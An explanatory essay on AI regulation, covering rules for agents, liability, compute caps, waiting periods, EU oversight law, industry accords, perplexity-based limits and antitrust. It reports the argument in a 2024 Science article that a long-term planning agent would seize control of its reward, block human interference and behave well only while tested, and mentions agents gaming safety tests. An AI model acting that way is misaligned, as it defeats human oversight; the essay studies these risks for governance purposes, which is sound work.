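Most companies that sell AI products build them on someone else's model. A rule can apply to the company that makes the general model, the companies that adapt it, or both. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) studied a performance rule, which sets a minimum level of safety and penalizes companies that fall short. They found that a weak minimum can leave products less safe than having no rule.

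This result occurs because the model maker invests in safety first, knowing what the law will require of the company that adapts the model. Suppose that, without a rule, the maker brings safety to 6 and the adapter raises it to 10. If a law requires adapters to reach 9, the maker can stop at 3, because the adapter has to make up the difference to stay in the market. The product ends up at 9 instead of 10. Without the law, the maker couldn't count on the adapter to do the extra work.

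Laufer and colleagues prove that this happens whenever costs rise with the square of the investment and the companies would have invested in both safety and performance without the rule. It happens only if the minimum is no higher than the level the market would have reached, and it doesn't happen when the rule applies only to the model maker. Suitable minimums for both companies can leave both better off, because each can invest knowing the other must meet its own minimum.

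*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several competing adapters who bargain with the model maker over fees. It finds that a minimum standard for either the adapters or the model maker raises investment in safety rather than backfiring, though a strict one cuts profits and might drive the model maker out of the market. Competition makes the adapters spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, while the model maker may spend too little because it doesn't receive the full benefit.

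This rests on favourable assumptions. Tsoy considers errors whose costs fall on the company that makes them, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and excludes catastrophes. Companies have reason to prevent such errors, and more competition can strengthen that reason. The model also assumes that extra spending on safety never makes the AI less useful. But boxed oracles and verified systems do make the product less useful, and the harm they are meant to prevent would fall mostly on other people.

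For a rule on agents, the order of events in Laufer and colleagues' model matters more than the exact costs. Suppose a law made only customers responsible for keeping a person in control, and set the requirement at a level most of them already met. The developer could then do less to stop its model from running unattended and leave customers to add the missing safeguards.

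## Requiring a safe design by law

A legislature can tell developers how to build a system, set a safety result that it must achieve, prohibit a class of systems, or make companies pay for the harm their systems do. Suppose that legislators want to stop AI agents from taking harmful actions that nobody approved. They could write any of these clauses:

| Kind of law | Possible clause | What the regulator has to observe | How it can fail |
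| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design rule | A person must approve every command before the agent runs it | The software and the approval records | The law keeps an old design in use after a better one appears |
| Performance rule | The agent may take a harmful, unapproved action in at most 1 task in 10,000 | Test results | The agent or its developer games the test |
| Ban on a class | Nobody may build an agent that can work alone for a week | What each system can do | Developers dispute whether their system belongs to the class |
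| Liability | The developer pays for all harm the agent does | The harm and its cause, afterwards | The developer can't pay |

Compliance with a design rule is fairly easy to check, but the rule can become outdated. For example, a law might require approval of every step a coding agent takes. If engineers then showed that it was just as safe to let the agent work freely on a test copy and to approve only the steps that affect anything outside it, companies would still have to pay for approval of every step until the legislature changed the law.

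Anthropic has had a similar problem with its own voluntary rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says that when the company fixes a list of safety requirements in advance, those that matter very little are likely to take up 95% of the compliance effort (his impression, not a measurement), while the list omits some of the biggest risks. He adds that a company can revise its own rules much more easily than a legislature can revise a statute.

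A performance rule avoids this problem, but it needs a good test. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails in fewer than 1 task in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 consecutive tasks without a failure. Even that shows only how the agent behaves during testing. Developers can game written evidence too. The newsletter thezvi expresses doubt that anyone could specify a risk report that an uncooperative company couldn't easily game, and claims that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for California's transparency law and another that it takes more seriously.

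Liability doesn't require lawmakers to choose a design in advance. Suppose that selling agents instead of tools earns a company an extra $2 billion a year, but brings a 1% annual chance of an accident that does $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion a year, so a company that had to pay for all of it would sell tools. But if the company owns only $100 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its expected payment is $1 billion a year and it makes more money by selling agents. Compulsory insurance would solve this problem by charging the company for the full expected damage, if any insurer could cover a $500 billion claim.

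### Aguirre's caps and safe harbours

Aguirre combines several of these kinds of law. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* give example limits of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it. A computer running at 10²⁰ operations per second would reach the training limit in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

The plan has four stages:

1. The US government asks companies to stop any new training run that might exceed the limit.
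2. Within about a year, developers register every run above 10²⁵ operations. Clusters capable of 10¹⁸ operations per second need regular permission from a remote "governor" to continue computing.
3. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips create an international agency, and companies report their totals to it as well.
4. The hardware reports directly to the agency, which can lower the limit as algorithms improve.

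A cluster at the 10¹⁸ threshold would take 116 days to reach the registration level and almost 32 years to reach the cap, so inspectors would be monitoring hardware far too small to exceed it quickly.

An obvious way around the cap would be to train a huge model, use its answers to train a small one, and report only the small model's computation. Under Aguirre's accounting method, the computation used to train the large model would count toward the small one's total, as would the computation used to produce any other AI-generated training data.

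Computing power is easier to measure than danger, but a fixed cap weakens as algorithms improve. If researchers halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that now requires eight times the limit would fit under it in three years. The cap also applies to every design, so a boxed oracle above the limit would be as illegal as an agent. Aguirre would let the agency raise the limit, however, if developers could offer something like provable guarantees. The cap would limit how far a conventional rival could outperform a slower design, but it would give nobody a reason to choose the slower design.

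Aguirre's liability rules would give developers such a reason. A company that built a highly general, capable and autonomous system would face strict liability, so it would pay for harm even if it had taken reasonable care. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover full damages from any one of the companies responsible. Executives and directors would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

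A developer could escape to the ordinary standard, under which American victims usually have to prove fault, by qualifying for a safe harbour. Several of these exemptions fit the three designs:

- The exemption for passive AI fits tool-only AI and perhaps boxed oracles.
- The exemption for AI with a guarantee of safety fits fully verified systems.
- The exemption for narrow AI fits products such as a verified firewall.

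Another exemption covers models well below the caps. To qualify, the developer has to supply only a credible estimate of the computing power used, while the other exemptions require a safety case that an agency or an accredited auditor approves.

If victims could prove fault in only one accident in five, a given risk would be five times as expensive for a company under strict liability as it would be under ordinary liability. A safe harbour would therefore be valuable mainly to companies that expected accidents.

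A capable chatbot would probably fail the test for passive AI, because customers can easily turn it into an agent. A boxed oracle might pass if the agency considered only changes that customers could make, since a customer who receives answers through a human reviewer has no access to the model. It would fail if the agency also considered what the developer could do by opening the box. Whether the rule makes boxed oracles viable could therefore depend on whose changes it requires the agency to consider.

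Joint and several liability reduces the problem of a developer too bankrupt to pay damages, because other liable companies could have to pay its share. A company that rents computers to the developer would then have reason to demand a safer design before signing the contract. But the threat of damages can't deter a company from risking a catastrophe that would kill everyone who could sue it.

Amodei would keep existing liability law, under which companies are liable when they fail to take reasonable care. He says, in a passage that thezvi quotes with approval, that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability. Every company would face the reasonable-care standard that Aguirre reserves for safer designs, so choosing a safer design would bring no automatic legal advantage.

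### A ban on long-term planners

*Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a 2024 article in *Science*, proposes banning developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, meaning systems that choose plans by how well they serve a goal over a long period. Michael Cohen, who led the work on the sealed-room system BoMAI, wrote it with Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell.

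The article argues that an agent trying to earn as much reward as possible over many years would gain by securing control of whatever supplies the reward. Because people might interfere with that control, a capable enough agent would also gain by preventing them from doing so. Testing can't rule this out, because an agent that recognises a test has a reason to behave well until it ends, and a test that gave it a real chance to take control would itself be dangerous. The article therefore proposes banning the building of such agents and strictly controlling the resources needed to build them.

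A regulator would have to act before a system exists, based on evidence about how its developer intends to train it. The law would have to define "sufficiently capable" and "long-term". A developer might call training on 16-hour tasks short-term because each task ends within days, while a regulator might worry that an agent that plans well for a week will also plan well for a year.

The ban would not cover BoMAI, because it seeks reward only within one session. It would also not cover tool-only AI trained to predict or answer questions, with no reward for long-term results. A verified agent that planned over years would remain illegal unless the law exempted verified agents.

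The ban would protect oracles and tools from competition with the most capable agents anyone might build. It would protect them less from current competitors, because a coding agent that finishes its work in an afternoon could stay on the market. Tool-only AI would still lose business to such agents, so it would need a wider ban or a separate limit on short-term agents to become viable.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

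The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would prohibit AI systems based on their abilities. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. People who broke the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution.

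The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, published two definitions of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary, includes AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* covers only AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. A model that equalled a good lawyer, doctor and programmer but surpassed none of them could be illegal under the summary's definition and legal under the press release's.

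Both versions also include any AI capable of disempowering humanity, whatever its level of general capability. No inspector could safely fully test for this. Because the penalty is prison, a cautious developer would probably stay well below any plausible interpretation of the threshold.

The ban makes no exception for safer designs. A boxed oracle more intelligent than people would be illegal under either definition, because both describe what a system can do, regardless of its connections to the world. Even a proof of safety wouldn't make a superintelligent system legal.

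Below that level, the outcome would depend on the new department. Its tasks would include supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands. It could decide to approve only isolated, verified or non-agentic systems, but the published summaries don't require it to. The pause would give developers of slow designs some time when their rivals couldn't advance, but that protection would end once the department started approving conventional systems.

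### Amodei's principles

Most of the five principles for legislation that Amodei published on 30 November 2026 concern testing, supervision and pace. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given capability level is developed in a particular jurisdiction. A law of this kind can leave the design entirely to the developer.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes the main provisions. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside companies with roughly an employee's access. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. A new model could not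 help build its successors until a waiting period had passed, and developers could not pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The power to block dangerous models is a performance rule. It could make a boxed oracle viable if agents kept failing the test for loss of control and the oracle passed, but that would require a test that can distinguish the two. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can yet reliably determine how dangerous a future model would be. According to Common Dreams, they warn that companies could carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". Lifland accepts that contested judgements seem unavoidable but would still rather have the government make them than companies.

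The waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, would bar a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. The rule would restrict one use of a model, whatever its design. Throughout the wait, a company could put an agent to work for customers but couldn't ask a boxed oracle for advice on designing its next frontier model.

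*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the developer file a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact parameters, with an auditor. A waiting period begins that day, and until it ends the developer may use that version only for safety testing. A regulator could start with ten days and raise the figure, perhaps to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named version to deal with a specific incident.

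The proposal covers a model once it is substantially more capable than the last model that completed its wait. If each model were instead compared with the version just before it, a developer could avoid the rule by making many small improvements. Suppose "substantially" means 10% on some agreed scale and each version improves on the previous one by 3%. The fourth version after the last model that waited would be 12.6% better than that model, so the rule would apply.

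Safety research is harder to regulate because some of it, such as teaching a model to notice its own mistakes, could make a model both safer and more capable. Anthropic exempts safety research from its voluntary wait, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company itself decides which work counts. A law with the same exemption would need evaluators who could see what researchers asked the model to do.

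### Why a 60-day wait gains about four months

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested Amodei's idea in the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI might accelerate its own development. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are short because the company continues its research during a wait with its best AI already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

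In a simplified example, the old model makes research twice as fast as people could do it alone, and the new one makes it 2.5 times as fast. Researchers using the old model for 60 days do what would have taken 48 days with the new one, so the wait delays them by 12 days. If every later model brought the same proportional gain, the delays would add up to four months after about ten generations.

The results depend on the model's assumption that AI speeds up AI research in this way. If better models did not speed up research, a wait would cause no delay. Lifland ran a separate analysis that assumed the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, which he calls generous. In that analysis, a wait of 60 to 90 days delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These delays are medians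 of wide distributions.

In his first essay on pacing, Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two". A 60-day wait gains 2.1 days of delay for each day of waiting. At that rate, gaining a year would require a wait of about 174 days. The wait would probably have to be longer, because the gain per day falls from 2.6 days for a 14-day wait to 2.1 for a 60-day one. The AI Futures Project has suggested a much stricter rule that would allow only AI trained at least nine months earlier to take part in AI research.

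An extra 126 days would do little for the most expensive of the three designs. At the rate of the seL4 project, 200 specialists could verify about 30,000 lines of code in that time, or less than 6% of a program the size of Bun. Boxed oracles wouldn't benefit much either, since the work of reading their answers continues after the delay is over.

### The price of testing and the price of a design

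Supporters of AI regulation sometimes argue that safety laws cost very little. The essayist Scott Alexander estimated that the rules under discussion in the United States would add at most 1–2% to training costs, according to Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. The estimate draws on a figure of about $25 million for testing, which is 0.1% of the $25 billion given for training runs. An increase of 1–2% would be $250 million to $500 million.

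In Gan's model of a race between developers, a design that needs 2% more computing power delays an 18-month programme by about three days. If that delay were the only burden, a developer could accept it without much help from a rule that applied to every developer.

Strange Loop Canon replies that the direct cost of compliance leaves out how much it slows work inside the company. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of its 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but the demands it makes on everyone else may cost far more than its salaries. The example doesn't include a measurement of that extra cost. But if compliance slowed all of an AI developer's work by 10%, an 18-month programme would take 20 months, a delay of two months instead of three days.

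Both figures apply to laws that don't change the product. A rule that prescribes a design can cost much more. At $36 an hour, the 10,500 to 42,000 reviewers needed to read everything that 30,000 agents write would cost about $0.8 billion to $3.1 billion a year. Even the lower figure exceeds Alexander's estimate for a $25 billion training programme, and it covers a workload the size of a single internal platform at one company. A strict tool-only rule would cost a company the revenue from its agents, which compliance budgets don't include.

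Low compliance costs are therefore a good argument for laws that require testing, but they don't show that a design rule would be affordable. The argument about friction also applies less to a clear, stable design rule, because a company can build approval buttons into its product once but may have to negotiate with evaluators over every new model.

### Human oversight in European law

European Union law already prescribes part of the design of some AI systems. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Depending on the system and its risks, an overseer must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act is in force, but this duty doesn't yet apply.

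Under most of Article 14, an AI system could still act as an agent, carrying out hundreds of steps by itself as long as a trained person could monitor and interrupt it. The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. For this use, the law comes close to requiring tool-only AI, and the user has to pay for two human checks per match.

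Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that affect them legally or in a similarly serious way. A bank that wants a computer to refuse loans must either involve a person in the decision or rely on an exception, such as the customer's explicit consent. Where no exception applies, the bank's rivals can't legally save money by leaving the person out.

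These laws regulate decisions about people in particular settings, not the general abilities of the underlying model. They also depend on how well people check the system's decisions, which an inspector could judge partly by how often employees disagree with it. Still, they show that a legislature can require human involvement without first defining an agent. It can specify which decisions the rule covers, whatever software the company uses to make them.

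### Whether rules protect large companies

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. He said the company was using fear to promote state rules that damaged start-ups. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, similarly objected to Amodei's later proposals. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his argument that large developers can afford "armies of lawyers", write the rules and close the market to newcomers.

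The objection is strongest for one-off expenses. A $50 million compliance programme takes 0.1% of revenue at a company with sales of $50 billion, and half at one with sales of $100 million. A rule that required proofs or sealed facilities would cost more to meet and could exclude more companies.

One reply is to exempt small developers. Amodei would require tests only for models above a threshold of computing power, and Aguirre proposes a separate safe harbour for small models. In his 2025 answer to Sacks, Amodei pointed out that the California law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Such exemptions protect most start-ups, but not one that tries to overtake the leaders, since it must bear the full cost once it approaches the frontier. Public funding for shared tools, such as Britain's programme for verification software, would help with that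 cost.

Another reply is that large companies have often pushed for weaker rules. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October 2026. According to Common Dreams, the draft would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they threatened imminent catastrophe. If Bullock is right, the greater danger is a law that barely changes how the leading companies behave.

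Le Pogam also complains that Amodei says much about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who would regulate it. Amodei does ask for a well-defined administrative process, and his earlier proposal includes protection against political favouritism. A design rule would leave officials less room for favouritism, because checking whether a computer has a network connection takes less judgement than deciding whether a model's risk is "unacceptable".

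### Congress in December 2026

By early December, Congress had not enacted any of these proposals. The Sanders–Casar bill faced "long odds" when it appeared in September because Republicans controlled both houses and had struggled to agree even on milder rules, according to the Associated Press report in Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). But ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties had asked their leaders that month to speed up pending AI bills.

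After the November elections, Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026). The Sanders–Casar bill will lapse when the current Congress ends, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They have said it should be a top priority for a Democratic majority.

Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in". If he vetoed a bill, supporters would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him. His own measures have been voluntary, including a June order that created a process for developers to share models with the government before release.

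States can act sooner, and California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws for frontier developers, though none requires any of the three designs. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and leave states largely free to go further. Under such a law, a state could still require human approval of an agent's actions within its borders. The October draft would have overridden some state laws, and a broader version could stop states from requiring that approval.

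## Industry standards and agreements between developers

Developers can adopt a common safety standard without waiting for Congress or a state legislature. A private standard has no legal force of its own, but a company may have to follow it to win a contract, buy insurance or defend itself in court.

### How a standard binds without a statute

A large customer can refuse to buy anything that doesn't meet a standard. For example, companies that sell cloud computing to US federal agencies generally have to pass a common security assessment called FedRAMP. Suppose an AI developer sells $50 billion of services a year, including $5 billion to agencies that decide to accept only tool-only AI. If it stopped selling agents altogether, it might lose $15 billion of sales. It would do better to build a separate tool-only version for the agencies, or to give up their business. Procurement can therefore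 fund a safe design, but it won't make that design the norm.

Insurers can also set conditions. Many require companies to use two-step logins before selling them cover against hacking. If a developer's agents made $40 million of payment errors a year and an approval button would prevent half of them, an insurer could offer up to $20 million off the premium for adding it. That would be a good reason to add the button, but not to give up billions of dollars in agent sales. Insurers also set premiums mainly from past claims, which are of little use for estimating the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe.

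Certification helps buyers who can't judge a system themselves. An independent body tests the system and licenses a mark to the seller, who may then be able to charge more for the system. Rivals can still sell uncertified systems to buyers who don't care about the mark.

A supplier or business partner that nobody can do without has more power to impose a standard. Contracts require shops that accept payment cards to follow the card industry's security standard, and a shop that refuses can lose the ability to take cards. The nearest equivalents in AI are the companies that sell advanced chips and rent out computing power. If one of them supplied every frontier developer, it could create a common rule by making a safe design a condition of sale. But it would lose business to suppliers that didn't do the same, and an agreement between suppliers to refuse customers would raise antitrust problems.

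Courts can also use a standard as evidence of what a reasonable company would have done. Following the rest of the industry isn't a complete defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tug owners supplied radios at the time. The judge, Learned Hand, later expressed negligence as a formula. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

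B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it and L is the loss. In the earlier example of a company that earns an extra $2 billion a year by selling agents, the expected damage was $5 billion a year, so by this formula the company should sell tools instead.

A court might not apply the formula that way, because it may regard a tool as a different product rather than a safer agent. In 1974 an appeals court refused to compare a Volkswagen van with an ordinary car whose longer front would have protected its passengers better in a crash. Negligence law also usually applies after an accident. It could in principle justify a very expensive design, but a company that doubts the accident will happen has little reason to adopt the design in advance.

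### Learning systems in safety-critical engineering

Engineers already work under standards that restrict AI in dangerous settings. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down a chemical reactor before it overheats. It has four safety integrity levels. For a function that operates continuously, level 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and level 4 requires fewer than one per 100 million hours.

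Testing alone can't show that a system meets the standard's highest level. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 100 million hours, engineers would have to run it for about 300 million hours (34,000 years) without a failure. The standard therefore also grades the methods engineers use to build the software, which makes it partly a design rule.

IEC 61508 discourages one use of AI in higher-integrity functions, though people sometimes describe it as a ban. A table of software techniques in the 2010 edition lists AI for correcting faults as "not recommended" at safety integrity levels 2 to 4 and makes no recommendation at level 1. An engineer who uses it at levels 2 to 4 must justify the choice and get the safety assessor's agreement. The entry doesn't cover a neural network that performs the safety function itself, although requirements written for conventional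 software would also be hard for such a network to meet.

A common solution is to let a learned system run the plant while a conventional one performs the safety function. The owner pays for both systems and loses production when the safety system stops the plant unnecessarily. This works because engineers can specify a dangerous temperature or pressure, which they can't do for harmful advice from a chatbot.

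The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. The agency left more autonomous systems for later. The guidance accepts models that finish learning before approval and then stay fixed. It doesn't cover models that continue to learn in service, because they could come to differ from the versions the agency assessed.

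A fixed model can't learn from new conditions until the manufacturer retrains it and gets the new version approved. If a manufacturer collected new data once a year, and retraining and approval took six months, the newest data in the model would be between 6 and 18 months old while the model was in service. This may hardly matter for an aircraft system that recognises runways, but it would matter much more for a system that detects new kinds of cyberattack.

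A similar rule for language models would be less restrictive than it sounds, because developers usually keep a model's parameters fixed between releases anyway. Its benefit would also be limited, because a model with fixed parameters can still run an agent that changes its behaviour by saving notes and reading them later.

Neither example shows that voluntary standards can support a costly design. An aircraft manufacturer accepts the delay because it can't legally sell an aircraft without approval, and its competitors need the same approval.

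### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the broadest agreement between American AI companies so far. President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, the accord relies on self-regulation with four layers of oversight, and Trump called it "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable.

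On 3 December the White House announced dates for putting it into practice, as CNA reported:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that monitor models' alignment and stop them from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways |
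| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. Those standards are internal, so six companies could end up with six different sets. A company with strict standards might then fail its audit while one with lax standards passed.

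The controls don't favour any of the three designs. A boxed oracle could easily meet a requirement not to access systems unexpectedly, but so could an agent that used only the systems its developer had listed. The accord also doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, so Gan's model predicts that it wouldn't slow the race.

A voluntary agreement between developers could acquire some legal force. If a company told customers that it had the promised controls when it didn't, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the claim as deceptive. After an accident, a victim's lawyer could also ask why the company had omitted a precaution that it had publicly accepted as reasonable. A developer that never signed the agreement would find that question easier to answer.

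### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

OpenAI has asked for an agreement that would restrict AI development. In its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how intelligent AI may become compared with people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards to pass each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved.

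Altman and Brockman want the standards to be shared so that cautious developers don't fall behind. They say OpenAI's pause in September put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. They also want the standards to allow different technical approaches, so the proposal combines a limit on capability with a performance rule, without prescribing a design.

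For the first limit, OpenAI would focus on whether people can monitor the model. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI doesn't say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Their preferred measure, alongside other tests, is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the correct tokens probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its average loss is

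L = −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n

and its perplexity is e^L. If a model gave three correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 50%, its loss would be 0.92 and its perplexity 2.5. It would be as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing between two and a half equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss of several models, under the name log-perplexity. Assuming natural logarithms, e^(−L) converts each loss into the typical probability that the model gave the correct token:

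| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected next range | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Pachocki prefers this measure to ordinary benchmarks because models soon get nearly every benchmark question right, after which the score is a poor measure of further progress. He also thinks AI could produce rapid improvements to training as early as 2027, faster than researchers could improve their monitoring of it. He wants an industry standard that sets a first limit and specifies what developers must achieve before they exceed it. One possible condition is a successor to current monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour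 in a model's written reasoning.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz calls perplexity a good candidate for tracking progress. He quotes a METR employee who doubts that it is exactly right for controlling the pace of AI but considers it much better than computing power alone, because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computers more efficiently.

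### Why perplexity is hard to compare

Pachocki acknowledges that laboratories train on different mixtures of data and test on different text. A model trained mostly on computer code will predict code better than an equally capable model trained mostly on novels. OpenAI measured the published scores on its internal code, so a rival can't reproduce them unless OpenAI shares that code.

The models also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 91, the one that divides it into 100 tokens has a loss of 0.91 per token, the same as GPT-4. The one that divides it into 130 tokens has a loss of 0.70 per token, which is in the range where Pachocki expects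 new and unknown abilities.

An independent tester could remove this difference by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. The tester could also use recent text that no company had trained on. But the choice of text could change which company reached the limit first. Developers would also have an incentive to score worse, because a worse score would let them keep training.

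Even a perfectly comparable perplexity score would not reflect some kinds of progress. Teaching a model to reason before it answers greatly increases what it can do without reducing its perplexity. A developer could therefore stop at the limit and still make its product more capable, which is one reason Pachocki would combine perplexity with other measurements.

The score also has an unknown minimum, because nobody can predict text perfectly. An improvement from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half of the remaining gap if the minimum were 0.60, but only an eighth if it were 0.30. Pachocki expects smaller gains to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the minimum, so limits set at equal intervals of the score could allow dangerously large leaps between one limit and the next.

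Perplexity is also the same for a boxed oracle, a chatbot and an agent that all run on the same model. A plan to promote a safe design would do best to use it as a trigger. For instance, developers could agree that any model with a loss below a set level would answer questions only from inside a box until monitoring improved. OpenAI's proposal would instead let each developer choose its own safeguards.

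### The lawsuit over the alleged slowdown

Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026, claiming that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this would give subscribers less for their money. The four want to represent all paid subscribers to those services in the United States (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

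The complaint relies largely on public statements by the companies' leaders. On 12 September, Amodei published his first essay on pacing, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each publicly agreed with it the same day. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the plaintiffs trace the coordination to July, when leading laboratories signed a statement about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow for safety, but they argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

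The case is still at an early stage. In October, the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). A federal judge in California refused to separate the company from the case, according to a 16 November report (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision did not address whether the alleged agreement was illegal.

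The plaintiffs will have to prove that an agreement existed. A company may lawfully decide on its own to slow down, even if it hopes others will follow. Public support for an essay is weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed schedule, although a court can infer one from what companies say and do.

Losing an antitrust case could be expensive, because successful plaintiffs in the United States can recover three times their loss. If a slowdown reduced the value of 50 million subscriptions by $2 a month for six months, the loss would be $600 million and the damages $1.8 billion. But plaintiffs would find it hard to prove what an unreleased model would have been worth.

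### Safety standards and limits on output

American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They usually judge a product standard under the rule of reason, which weighs its benefits to competition against its harms. A standard for plugs, for example, keeps some designs off the market but lets every manufacturer compete to make appliances that fit the same socket.

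Under US antitrust law, safety doesn't excuse an agreement not to compete. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court rejected the idea that competition itself was unreasonable. The plaintiffs in the AI case are making an argument much like the court's.

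Calling an agreement a standard doesn't guarantee lenient treatment under antitrust law. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1988, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring had packed a standards meeting with people recruited to vote against plastic pipes. The court denied them immunity. It said that private safety standards can benefit competition if they rest on expert judgement and the process prevents companies with a financial interest from biasing the standards.

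These cases suggest how a court might treat several possible AI agreements, though none of them involved AI:

| Agreement between developers | Probable treatment |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody releases a new model before June | A restriction of output, illegal whatever the motive |
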